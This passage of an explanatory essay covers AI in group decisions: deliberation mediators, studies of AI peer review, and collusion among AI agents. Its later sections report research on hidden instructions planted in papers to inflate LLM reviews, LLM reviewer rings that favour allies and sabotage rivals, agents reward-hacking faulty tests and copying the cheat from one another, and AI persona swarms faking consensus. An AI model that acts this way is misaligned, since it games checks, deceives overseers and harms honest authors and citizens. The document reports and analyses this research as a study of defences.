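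Sætra also worries that people may stop questioning a statement because they see its source as neutral. The AI's statements were rated as less biased, which could be because they were fairer or because people trust a machine more. Showing participants identical statements labelled as human or AI work would distinguish these explanations.

### Participation, quality and equality

Tessler, Evans and colleagues replied to these concerns in January 2026 in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* They start from what Fishkin calls a trilemma. Democracies want many people to take part, count equally and think carefully, but existing methods achieve only two of the three. A referendum gives millions an equal vote without asking them to deliberate. An online forum lets anyone argue, but organised or confident groups dominate. A deliberative poll combines equality with careful thought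 but includes only a few hundred people.

An AI mediator might ease this trade-off because, unlike a human mediator, it can read thousands of opinions. The reply concedes that a statement drawn from 1,000 opinions would be hard to check and might be short and bland. It proposes working in stages. A thousand residents would form 100 virtual tables of ten, and each table would agree on a statement. Groups of ten tables would then combine their statements, and a final round would combine the ten results. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage.

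Dividing the process into stages makes it easier to check but can distort the outcome. Suppose each stage adopts the position of a six-to-four majority. A position then needs six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters, so 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 residents out of 1,000 could be enough to win. A minority of 200 spread evenly over the tables would have two members at each and might disappear in the first round. A mediator that finds common ground would reduce this danger, and random seating would make the required concentration of 216 people very unlikely. Someone who chose the seating could manipulate the outcome in the same way as someone who draws electoral districts.

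One complaint is that participants never meet. The reply accepts that digital mediation may lose the trust and empathy of face-to-face talk, but says it lets people state their true opinions without fear of being judged. How much the loss matters depends on the purpose. Neighbours in a conflict may need to rebuild trust, while a committee may only need a text. The reply says it is still an empirical question whether a policy drafted without personal contact would hold up as well later on.

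The reply says less about shared reasoning. It acknowledges that the original design left out the quality of the information behind people's opinions, so a group could endorse a statement that rests on a false belief. It suggests balanced briefings, fact-checking by participants, and AI that answers questions before the group meets. These remedies could improve the reasons people start with, but they would not show whether people who endorse the same statement share any reasons for it.

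### The power to set the agenda

A moderator can affect the outcome without expressing an opinion. On Stanford's platform, the administrator normally sets the order of the topics, the time for each and the arguments that appear on screen. The platform draws on those arguments when it prompts quiet members, so it never suggests one that the organisers left out.

Even a neutral timekeeping rule can favour earlier topics. At the start of each topic, the platform divides the time left among the remaining topics. A group that doesn't vote to move on can overrun by 20%, except on the last topic. If four topics share 40 minutes equally and the group always overruns by the full 20%, the topics get 12, 11.2, 10.1 and 6.7 minutes, so the last gets little more than half as much time as the first.

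Whoever drafts the options has even more power. Suppose five residents want speed limits of 20, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and each prefers the option closest to the limit they want. If the drafter offers only 40 and 50, the group chooses 40 by four votes to one, which looks like near consensus. But 30 would have beaten 40 by three votes to two. Even with an accurate count, high approval of the winning option doesn't show whether a more popular one was left out.

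The Habermas Machine makes this kind of selection when it drafts the candidate statements and again when it predicts the rankings that eliminate most of them. A group that sees four of 32 drafts can't vote for the other 28. The predictions may also be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. Their views would then count for less in the simulated election, though they could still rank the surviving drafts and criticise the winner.

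Human moderators and mediators have these powers too, and some abuse them, but across many rooms their biases partly cancel out. If each of 100 human moderators shifts their room by 3 points in a random direction, the average shift across the event is typically about 0.3 points. If the same AI moderates all 100 rooms and shifts each by 3 points in the same direction, the average shift is 3 points.

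### Audits that could detect a tilt

If every room has the same moderator, comparing the rooms can't reveal a bias they all share. An organiser could randomly assign some rooms to a human moderator or a different AI system and compare how opinions change. The organiser could also randomise the order of topics in each room to see whether a proposal does better when it comes first.

An auditor can also use each room's logs to compare participants' speaking time, waiting time and prompts with the opinions they held beforehand. If supporters of a proposal waited longer or received fewer prompts than opponents, the difference would need explaining. Stanford's platform already skips some prompts at random, so its operators can estimate how much a prompt changes who speaks.

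An AI mediator is easier to test than a human one in one respect, because an auditor can run it again on the same opinions. One useful test is to rewrite a participant's paragraph in a different dialect, without changing its meaning, and check whether the predicted ranking changes. Another is to give the system some groups split three to two for a proposal and others split three to two against it. A fair system should lean equally far towards the majority in both cases. Detecting a small bias takes many trials. If the statements for evenly divided groups favoured one side 55% of the time, an auditor would need about 800 such groups for an 80% chance of detecting the bias.

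The simulated election needs its own audit. Participants later rank some of the same statements themselves, and comparing those rankings with the predicted ones, for each group of participants as well as on average, shows how often the model was wrong and for whom. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* suggests letting people see and correct the model's predictions about them during the process. Publishing the rejected drafts would help with the missing-option problem, as would letting any member add a statement to the final ballot.

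Auditors also need to know which standard they are testing against. After the critiques, the Habermas Machine gave minorities more weight than their share of the group. This is a fault if each person's opinion should count equally, but a merit if the aim is a statement that as few people as possible reject. Organisers would have to choose between these standards before the discussion starts, because afterwards each side could argue for the standard that favours it.

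## Peer review with AI reviewers

Journals and conferences also have to decide what they want from peer review before they can tell whether AI improves it. Referees look for errors, help editors select papers, and advise authors on improving their work. An AI reviewer could be better than people at one of these jobs and worse at another.

Human referees are not very consistent in choosing which papers to accept. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS had two committees independently review some of the same papers. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that roughly half of the accepted papers would have received a different decision from other reviewers. If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, the two disagree about 25% of them. Committees that drew lots would disagree about 37.5%, so the reviewers' judgement does affect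 the outcome, but many decisions still depend on luck.

Human reviewers also miss errors. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted. GPT-4, now an old model, could find some flaws of this kind. An AI reviewer therefore doesn't have to be very good to be useful, at least for finding errors.

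### A ban that many reviewers ignored

In 2026, ICML, one of the largest machine learning conferences, had two policies on reviewers' use of LLMs. One banned it entirely. The other let reviewers use LLMs to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Authors could require the ban, and 29% did.

This left 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either rule. The organisers randomly moved 10% of these papers to the ban, and Kim and colleagues compared that 10% with the rest.

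| Average outcome per paper | LLMs banned | Limited use allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Score, from 1 to 6 | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Reviewers' confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Length of reviews, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |

Only the difference in length was statistically significant. The senior researchers who oversaw the reviewing also rated the reviews in the second group slightly higher, by 0.08 on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, but controlling for length halved that difference. In an earlier experiment at NeurIPS, evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that had been padded with useless text, so the remaining difference may not reflect better reviews.

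The comparison between papers does not cleanly separate the two rules, because a paper in the second group could still have some reviewers who were under the ban. Kim and colleagues therefore also randomly assigned 1,920 reviewers who were willing to follow either rule to one of the two, and looked at 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each of these reviewer groups. The two groups' scores differed by 0.002 points on average (95% confidence interval −0.067 to 0.071).

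But many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey after reviewing ended, 22.5% of reviewers banned from using LLMs said they had used one. Among those with limited permission, 91.5% said they had used one, and 36.5% reported a use that their rule forbade, such as having the model suggest criticisms. Those who broke the rules often blamed their workload or said they were unsure what was allowed.

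The experiment therefore measures the effect of a rule, which is smaller than the effect of using an LLM. If a rule changes scores only by changing who uses an LLM, the effect of use is the difference in scores divided by the difference in use. According to the survey, use differed by 69 percentage points, so this division widens the confidence interval to about 0.1 points either way. That would still rule out any large effect on average scores.

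But people may not admit to breaking a rule, and the survey left out reviewers the organisers had caught. A commercial detector classified 48% of the randomised reviewers' texts as human-written under the ban and 35% under limited permission. If use differed by only 13 percentage points, the interval would extend about half a point either way, which is enough to change the decision on many papers. The true gap in use is probably wider, because a detector can't identify a reviewer who asked an LLM to explain a proof and then wrote the review alone.

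Even if every reviewer had followed the rules, this would not have been a test of AI reviewers, because both rules left the judging to people. An average change near zero can also hide individual changes that cancel out. One reviewer admitted to being "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment", and nobody knows how many such changes went in each direction.

### One AI review for every paper

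AAAI-26, another large AI conference, had an AI system write its own review of each paper. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system examined each paper's argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance in separate stages. It could search the web for related work and run code to check the mathematics. It then drafted a review, looked for unsupported claims in the draft, and revised it. Reviewing all 22,977 papers took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper.

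Each paper received one clearly labelled AI review in addition to at least two human reviews. The AI reviews gave no score or recommendation and did not replace any human reviewers. Authors and committee members could then rate any review by scoring their agreement with nine statements about it from −2 to 2.

Respondents rated AI reviews better on six of the nine statements, with the largest leads for identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the reader had not considered (0.61). On the other three, respondents found them more likely to make too much of minor issues (by 0.38 points), contain technical errors of their own (0.22) and include bad suggestions (0.11). Overall, 54% found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not.

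Everyone knew which reviews were AI-written. The survey was optional, and authors returned only 575 questionnaires about AI reviews, so people with strong feelings may be overrepresented. The written comments are more informative about what was wrong with the reviews. The most common complaint was that the AI judged novelty and importance poorly, followed by nitpicking and excessive length. Some people also said it misread equations and tables.

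A separate test by Biswas and colleagues fits that pattern. They planted 783 errors in published papers and had another model check whether the system's reviews mentioned them. The reviews caught 76% of the errors in correctness but only 45% of those about a paper's significance. The full system caught 64% of all the errors, compared with 43% for a single prompt without the stages. These figures don't account for false alarms.

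About 47% of committee members agreed that the AI review had found something a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49% agreed that it had overlooked something a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper.

### AI against well-paid experts

The most favourable result for AI reviewers comes from a Harvard study, *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026). It used 124 manuscripts from rapidPeer, a service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before authors submit them to a journal. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) recounts an earlier argument by the psychologist and editor Paul Bloom that AI should be compared with the median referee, who is tired and unpaid. King and Worthington compared AI with stronger human reviews. Of the 74 authors who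 answered a survey about their human review, 88% rated its quality as high or very high.

Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed every manuscript twice, once with the instructions the experts had received and once with a custom prompt and web search. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then compared each AI review with the human one in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports that the AI review with the custom prompt and web search won 132 of 134 comparisons, and that in the other two the choice changed with the order. AI reviews also won in each of the seven areas that King and Worthington examined, including methods, theory and use of sources.

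One objection is that an AI judged the AI reviews. In *Is AI review better than human review?*, the bioinformatician Heng Li (2026) points out that models reason similarly, and models from different companies do share many errors. When King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style, the judge still preferred the AI reviews. It was therefore probably not just favoring the AI's prose, but GPT-5.5 and Claude could still give weight to the same criticisms.

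Human judgements reduce this worry but don't remove it. Three former journal editors each compared ten pairs of reviews without knowing which were AI-written, and they chose the AI's review in 26 of the 30 cases. Even if the 30 judgements are independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 69% to 96%, though that is still a clear majority. Li objects that the editors had not read the papers as closely as authors or referees do. Without a close reading, an editor can tell whether a criticism is clear and specific, but not so easily whether it is true or central to the paper.

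A check of individual claims against the manuscripts found that 5.5% of the assessed claims in the AI reviews were wrong (57 of 1,039), compared with 15.9% in the human reviews (152 of 956). The AI wrote these reviews without web access. An accurate review can still be unimportant. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports a further test in which GPT-5.5 received the full manuscript along with the two reviews and again preferred the AI review in at least 132 pairs. This result answers the objection about careless reading, but only for the AI judge.

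*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) collects other criticisms: few of the papers were qualitative, an LLM generated the dimensions of comparison, and the editors may not have been specialists in the papers' subjects. Erz still believes that LLMs are excellent at reviewing papers.

A more basic limit is that the experiment covered only one purpose of peer review, advising authors. RapidPeer asks its experts to help the author and tells them not to focus on whether the paper suits a particular journal. King and Worthington did not test whether AI reviews would help editors select better papers or help authors improve their papers more. Turner accepts the result for advice to authors but thinks an accountable person should still decide what to publish.

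### Why other comparisons disagree

Human reviewers did better in two other studies. Li reports that in Lemberger and colleagues (2026), authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. King and Worthington cite a comparison of reviews of 119 articles at the medical journal BMJ Open, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. But they also cite a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, in which two editors who didn't know which reviews were AI-written rated those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini higher than the human ones on five of seven criteria.

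The choice of judge alone doesn't explain these differences. Authors preferred the AI reviews on most criteria at AAAI-26 but the human ones in the study by Lemberger and colleagues. Authors know their papers best, but they may also favour a review that asks for less work. The human reviews also differed between studies, as did the AI systems, which ranged from a chatbot with one prompt to a process with several stages. *CMU Paper Reviewer*, which had scientists judge individual criticisms, found GPT-5.2 nearly even with the best human reviewers, as its full review matched or exceeded that of the top-rated human on 48.6% of papers.

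Li is concerned about what happens after the review, because most journals require authors to answer every point and Li has seen an AI raise more than 30 on a single paper. AAAI-26 did not require authors to answer the AI review point by point. If it had, they might have found the thoroughness they praised a burden.

### Good reviews that repeat each other

A quality score rates one review at a time, but an editor needs a set of reviews, and a second review that repeats the first adds little even if both are excellent. Baumann and colleagues measured this overlap on papers submitted to ICLR 2026, also an AI conference. They had AI reviewers assess 60 of the papers and computed how similar the reviews were in meaning and wording, on a scale where 1 is the closest match.

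| Reviews compared | Human reviewers | AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Different reviews of the same paper | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Reviews of different papers | 0.47 | 0.55 (Claude), 0.65 (GPT-5.1) |

The AI reviewers wrote similar reviews even for different papers, which can't be explained by two reviewers finding the same real weakness in one paper. They relied on stock questions, and the phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers. The most common phrases in the human reviews each appeared for fewer than 1% of papers. The contrast between AI and human reviewers grew stronger when Baumann and colleagues looked only at weaknesses and questions, so similar summaries alone can't explain it.

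The gap was much smaller among the conference's 75,800 actual reviews. A detector had labelled 21% of them as fully AI-generated, and the similarity of these reviews across papers was 0.486, compared with 0.467 for the others. The people who submitted the AI-generated reviews presumably used various models and prompts, whereas the test used one prompt for all its AI reviewers. Asking each AI reviewer to examine a different aspect, as the AAAI-26 system did in its stages, might reduce the repetition further.

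Baumann and colleagues also found that human scores predicted the conference's decisions better than AI scores did. In a randomly chosen pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average human score about 82% of the time and the higher average AI score about 71% of the time. This is weak evidence that the human scores were more accurate, because the people who made the decisions saw the scores and may have followed the human reviewers. The NeurIPS experiment also showed how much such decisions depend on luck.

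### Scores that change with the run or the model

An LLM's word choices are partly random, so the same model can give the same paper different scores on different runs. Small variations matter most for papers near the threshold. Suppose a model's scores for one paper are normally distributed with a mean of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and the paper needs a 6 to pass. A single run passes it 31% of the time. An author or a biased reviewer who can run the model five times and keep the best score will get a pass 84% of the time. If the conference instead averages nine runs of its own, the chance falls to 7%.

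An organiser can measure this variation before using a model. This is hardly possible with a person, who remembers the first reading. Setting the model's temperature to zero removes most of the random variation, but the model then repeats mistaken scores as reliably as correct ones. Comparisons may be steadier than scores. In King and Worthington's experiment, reversing the order of two reviews changed GPT-5.5's preference in only 2 of 134 pairs, though the reviews may have differed so much that the choice was easy.

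Switching to another model can change a paper's score more than rerunning the same one. *Research Analysis* compares three AI reviewers whose scores for the same paper differed by 2.4 points on average on a six-point scale. Much of this gap arose because some reviewers were harsher than others, with average scores of 2.3, 3.0 and 4.2. An organiser can correct for this by comparing each score with that reviewer's own average. Without the correction, a paper's outcome depends on which model reviews it. According to *Can AI replace human paper reviewers*, all 751 AI reviews in the same data gave the highest possible confidence rating, so these ratings can't be used to spot the disagreements.

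Reviewers can differ in severity and still rank papers similarly. In the test by Baumann and colleagues, the AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other, although GPT-5.1 gave an average of 7.3 out of 10 and Claude 6.1. The human reviewers gave an average of 4.3, and their scores correlated at only 0.15 with the AI scores.

### Papers written to influence the machine

Authors can hide text in a paper that people don't see but an LLM reads as an instruction, for example to write a favourable review. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 898 papers from NeurIPS and ICLR. Simple hidden instructions raised many low-scoring papers to a score that would normally mean acceptance, although some families of models resisted much better than others. Most of the models also overrated weak papers with no hidden text.

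ICML's organisers used the same weakness to enforce their ban. They hid instructions in the papers that told any LLM to include two unusual phrases in its output, then searched the reviews for those phrases. They found violations in about 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 reviews written under the ban and rejected 497 papers by the offending reviewers. The survey suggests that they caught only a small part of the forbidden use. Their method would not have detected reviewers who only asked an LLM to polish their own text, without giving it the paper.

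Conferences can forbid hidden instructions and screen papers for them, but authors can also influence an AI reviewer without hiding anything. Baumann and colleagues gave an LLM a paper and its AI review and told it to rewrite the paper without adding experiments. The rewriting cost about 25 cents per paper and raised AI scores by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. Most of the changes were stylistic, such as more cautious or more emphatic wording, and many of the more substantial ones were interpretations that the results didn't support.

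Human referees also respond to good presentation, and clearer writing deserves some credit. But a trick that works on one human referee may fail on the next, whereas these rewrites raised the scores given by all three models that Baumann and colleagues tested. If many conferences relied on similar models, an author could use the same successful style at all of them.

### An added reader or a deciding vote

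All these faults do less damage when the AI only adds a review for people to read. An editor or author can check a false criticism against the paper and dismiss it, though this takes some time. A repeated point does little harm. If a hidden instruction turns the AI review into empty praise, the human reviewers can still object. The editor can't check a score this way, because an average of four scores doesn't show that one of them rests on a misread table.

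In the test by Baumann and colleagues, Claude scored papers roughly two points higher than people did. If an AI reviewer with the same tendency takes one of four seats, the paper's average rises by about half a point. This doesn't affect which papers are accepted if every paper has the same AI reviewer and the conference accepts a fixed number, since all papers gain equally. But if only some papers have one, as happens when reviewers use AI covertly, those papers get an advantage unrelated to their quality. An official AI vote for every paper could therefore be fairer than a ban that many reviewers ignore.

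Giving AI a vote could also improve decisions, because human reviewers are inconsistent and another informed opinion could help if its errors differ from theirs. The specially trained models described earlier judged management research pitches better than experts did. The correlation of 0.15 between AI and human scores could mean either that the AI offers a different informed opinion or that its scores contain little information, and only an independent measure of quality can show which.

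Organisers can measure an AI reviewer's accuracy on some questions by planting errors in papers, or by checking whether it would have flagged work that later failed to replicate. If it does well on such tests, it would be reasonable to give it a vote on whether a proof or an analysis is correct. Nobody has a comparable test for judging whether a result is important enough to publish, and respondents at AAAI-26 found the AI weakest at this.

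An AI reviewer without a vote can still influence the decision. If three referees and an editor all read the same AI review before forming their own opinions, a mistake in it can influence all four. Referees could avoid this by submitting their own reviews first. An experiment at ICLR 2025 used a similar order, giving reviewers AI feedback on reviews they had already written. Kim and colleagues report that 27% of those who received feedback revised their reviews, and that evaluators who didn't know which version was which found the revised ones more informative.

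Some proposals give AI more responsibility. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (Bhargava, Bana and colleagues, 2026) proposes using AI as a front-line reviewer whose comments authors could contest, with people overseeing the process. King and Worthington suggest that journals publish an official prompt for authors to run themselves. Authors would then submit the resulting review with a letter explaining where they disagree. As Turner describes the plan, the editor would compare that review with a second AI review from a secret prompt and call in human referees for the hard cases.

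The editor formally decides under this plan, but the AI reviews would help determine which cases look hard. A flawed paper that both reviews praised might never reach a human referee. The secret prompt gives some protection against authors who tailor their papers to the public prompt, but less if the same changes earn praise under both prompts. A journal could find out how often both reviews praise a flawed paper by also sending a random share of the apparently easy papers to human referees, without showing them the AI reviews.

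## Collusion and voting blocs

Collusion is coordination among some members of a group, hidden from the others, to steer the outcome. Procedures have much weaker protection against it than against manipulation by someone acting alone, such as an author who tailors a paper to an AI reviewer.

AI agents can come to act as a bloc in three ways. One operator may run several of them and give them all the same secret instruction. Agents with different operators may start to coordinate through repeated interaction. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) mentions pricing agents that reach high prices without explicit communication. Copies of one model may also act alike without any contact. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, and most chose "A" before interacting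 with anyone.

Copies of an AI agent that act alike aren't colluding, because they haven't agreed on anything, but their votes have the same effect as a colluding bloc's. A secret instruction from an operator is worse than the shared errors described earlier, because the instructed bloc always favours the operator's side, whereas shared errors can favour either side.

### What ten votes can decide

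Suppose 101 members decide by majority. Ninety-one of them vote independently, each as likely to vote yes as no, and the other ten always vote together. If the 91 cast between 41 and 50 yes votes, the proposal passes if the bloc votes yes and fails if it votes no. Their yes votes average 45.5 with a standard deviation of √91/2, or about 4.8, so the bloc decides the result about 70% of the time. If all 101 members voted independently, any one of them would decide the result 8% of the time.

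The bloc of ten loses power when the others lean one way. If each of the 91 other voters votes yes with probability 0.55, the bloc decides 52% of questions. That share falls to 19% at 0.6 and to less than 1% at 0.7. The bloc also loses power if the others influence each other, because lopsided results are then more common. With a correlation of 0.1 between the 91 votes, it would decide only about a quarter of evenly balanced questions.

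Blocs therefore matter most on closely divided questions and in small groups. The hospital panel has seven people and five agents, and seven votes make a majority. If the people voted by coin flip, five agents that always voted together would decide the outcome 93% of the time.

### The risk of recruiting people

People who want to collude have to find partners, any of whom may refuse, tell others or break their promise. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) analyses a case where strangers collude in peer review. Large computer science conferences let reviewers bid for the papers they want to review, and some authors now advertise on social media for partners who will bid on their paper and give it a high score in return for the same favour.

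One reviewer must first reveal which paper is theirs to a stranger, who may report them. Neither can see whether the other placed the agreed bid. Once assigned the partner's paper, a reviewer gains nothing by keeping the promise, because whether their own paper is accepted depends on the partner's review. In the single-round model, nobody keeps the promise, however valuable a publication is.

The arrangement can last if the partners expect to meet again at later conferences. Let δ be the weight a reviewer gives to the next round relative to this one, including the chance that the partnership survives until then. Collusion is sustainable if

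δ ≥ (dπ + e)/b + c/(ρb),

where d is the chance of detection, π the penalty, e the effort of writing a convincing false review, b the value of receiving one, c the cost of the bid and ρ the chance that the bid succeeds. LLMs reduce e. In a simulated population, the share of reviewers who could sustain collusion rose from 68.2% when e was 40% of b to 91.9% when it was 8%. These percentages depend on values that Xing and Brian had to assume. Colluders can also avoid the effort without AI, by letting the paper's author write the review.

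An operator who runs ten agents can form a voting bloc without recruiting strangers or relying on their promises. Agents with different operators may also collude more reliably than people do. In the simulations reported in *When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), LLM reviewers told they belonged to an alliance gave allies' papers the top score at least 83% of the time. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports no evidence so far that any agent tried to report or stop the group in one incident where agents coordinated.

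### Reviewer rings and the size of the pool

Li and colleagues simulated 6,660 conferences with up to 10,000 agents, which followed mathematical rules, and 90 small conferences with LLM agents. They found that a ring's reach under random assignment depends on an exposure index,

E = Rm/A,

where R is the number of reviewers per paper, m the number of allies an author has, and A the number of reviewers in the pool (strictly, not counting the author). E is the average number of allies among a paper's reviewers. The chance that the paper gets at least one ally lies between 1 − e⁻ᴱ and E.

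An author in a 20-member ring has 19 allies. With four reviewers per paper and a pool of 10,000, the expected number of allies reviewing a given paper is 4 × 19/10,000, or 0.0076, so fewer than one of the ring's papers in a hundred has an ally as a reviewer. A false top score changes the decision on only about 31% of the papers that receive one. As a result, collusion got 0.243% of the ring's papers accepted.

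Bidding removes this protection. If the conference grants each ally's bid with probability g, the chance of getting at least one ally is at least 1 − (1 − g)ᵐ, however large the pool is. When the conference granted 30% of allies' bids, almost every paper got an ally, and the ring won 71.0% of its papers through collusion. To keep the chance of an ally below 10%, the conference would have to grant fewer than 0.55% of these bids.

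A larger pool also protects against collusion only if the ring doesn't grow with it. Few people could recruit 2,000 accomplices, but an operator could register 2,000 AI reviewers if nobody checked who they were. In a pool of 10,000, E would then be 0.8, and even random assignment would give 59% of the ring's papers at least one ally.

The bounds on exposure are theorems, so they hold for any reviewers a conference assigns this way. The simulations can't show how common rings are or how many people would join one. LLM agents are poor stand-ins for people here because the fabrication rate depends on the model. Agents acting as authors fabricated more than half of their papers when running on a Qwen model and fewer than 1% when running on a DeepSeek model. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) also describes social simulation with LLM agents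 as still unreliable.

The LLM runs are more informative about AI members. Reviewers could also sabotage rivals by scoring them below their honest assessment. DeepSeek agents in a ring did this in 75% of possible cases, compared with 12% for agents outside one. When Li and colleagues told ring members to care only about their own papers, the rate was still 39%. The Qwen agents showed a smaller difference in the same direction. Telling AI members that they belong to a team may therefore make them hostile to everyone else.

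### Harm that averages conceal

Collusion rings can seriously harm individual authors with little effect on the conference. In Xing and Brian's simulation of 6,000 submissions, with 5% of reviewers colluding, the most effective strategy displaced 70 papers by honest authors. The average quality of accepted papers fell by only 0.002 standard deviations, because the displaced papers were about as good as their replacements.

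Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CABAL*, found a similar pattern with LLM reviewers and 100 synthetic papers. When reviewers coordinated their bids, the share of targeted papers assigned to an allied reviewer rose from under 30% to over 70%. Allies scored these papers about two points higher on a ten-point scale than honest reviewers did. Yet the 30 highest-scoring papers overlapped with an independent grader's top 30 almost as much as before.

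Reviewers' bids alone rarely identify colluders, since honest experts in the same field also bid on the same papers. One detector found 16 of the 18 colluders in Zhou and colleagues' data, but it flagged 89 reviewers in total. A stricter one flagged about four reviewers, of whom three were colluders. Xing and Brian scored detectors from 0 to 1 on a measure that penalises both missed colluders and false accusations, and none exceeded 0.322.

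In July 2026 the AI conference AAAI-27 reported evidence of coordinated bidding and then stopped pairs of authors from reviewing each other's papers. In Xing and Brian's simulation, a similar rule reduced the success of colluding pairs by about a fifth but barely affected rings of three or more.

### Cheating that spreads by example

Agents can also form an unplanned bloc by copying one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems. Each problem included a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

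When agents running on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

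Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' unlabelled code. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system had approved anything. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record left the cheat unlabelled, and 82% if it marked the cheat as accepted. The choice of model mattered even more. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

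These agents were not colluding, because they had no hidden plan. Some of the cheating may also have spread through ordinary learning, since agents who saw the cheat learned the only way to pass. When the networks moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Still, AI referees who could read earlier reviews marked as accepted would be in a similar position, and one shortcut that an editor let through could spread to many of them.

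### Committed minorities and invented crowds

A small bloc can sometimes change the convention everyone else follows. Ashery and colleagues paired LLM agents at random and rewarded each pair for choosing the same name. Once the whole population used one name, the team added committed agents that always used another. In comparable experiments with people, about 25% of the group had to be committed before the rest switched. Among LLM agents, the threshold ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the names.

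Flint and colleagues found that the size of the committed minority needed also depends on the direction of the change. In their model of a large DeepSeek population, a committed minority of 3% could move everyone from the word "sadness" to "joy", but the reverse took more than 63%. A group too small to impose its word directly could sometimes succeed by first moving the population to a third word. Such indirect routes were rare, and fewer than 10% of them reduced the total number of committed agents needed.

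Every member in these experiments was an AI agent, and the rules rewarded agreement for its own sake, as in the tangram game. A panel that weighs evidence might resist more. But the range of thresholds is evidence against any general rule that a group is safe if AI agents fill less than, say, a quarter of the seats.

One operator can also pose as many participants in a deliberation that includes people. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes AI personas that keep their own identities and memories, pursue a common goal in different tones, and adapt to the replies they get. In an online consultation that anyone can join, such personas could make a fringe position look like a consensus.

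Schroeder and colleagues offer a warning rather than experimental results. They note that a Russian campaign on Twitter in 2016 had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and that 1% of users saw 70% of its content. But that campaign relied on human labour, and AI removes much of the work of running more accounts and tailoring their posts.

### Four defences and what they cost

The table compares how well four defences work against each way that a bloc can form.

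| Defence | Agents run by one operator | Agents that start to coordinate | Copies that act alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Works if they are a small share of the pool | Works if they are a small share of the pool | Works if they are a small share of the pool |
| One verified person per seat | Forces the operator to recruit people | Little effect | Little effect if people rely on the same model |
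| Disclosure of model and operator | Works if the information is true | Little effect | Works if the information is true |
| Tests for joint voting | Work after many decisions | Work after many decisions | Can't distinguish them from colluders |

Random assignment gives some papers to less suitable reviewers. In Xing and Brian's simulation, limiting the chance of any particular match preserved 96.8% of match quality and cut the success of the strongest strategy from 67% to 31%. Random assignment also makes human colluders distrust each other, because they can't tell a partner who never bid from one who bid and lost. This distrust doesn't arise when one operator controls several agents, because the operator knows how each one bid.

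A random draw for a panel needs a pool of real people. If a bloc has ten of 1,000 candidates, the chance that it gets two or more of twelve seats is about 0.6%. If its operator can add 500 invented candidates, the bloc will get about four seats on average.

Verifying that each seat belongs to a different person prevents one operator from filling many seats. Anyone who wants a bloc must then recruit accomplices, any of whom might talk. The Debrief's *Malicious AI Swarms Could Hijack Democracy* quotes Kevin Leyton-Brown, Schroeder's co-author on the paper: "When one operator can speak through thousands of masks, that independence collapses." The checks take staff time and exclude people without suitable documents. They also create a record of who took part, which may deter people who have reason to fear exposure.

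Disclosing the model and operator behind each agent lets an organiser keep copies off the same panel. Attackers can also use this information to choose which model to target, and some operators will want to keep their systems confidential. Dishonest operators can lie about what they are running. An organiser could prevent that by running all the agents itself, but it would then have to pay for them and would control every AI member.

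Statistical tests can flag members whose combined influence is unusually large. In *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review*, Rabinovitz, Gonen and colleagues (2026) remove a suspected group's reviews and compare the change in results with the change from removing random groups of the same size. They added simulated collusion to data from a conference with 2,594 submissions. Together, their tests caught most kinds of collusion once a group had about 20 members, and each test flagged fewer than 1% of honest groups. The method needs an honest majority and many decisions, so it would not work for a jury that meets once.

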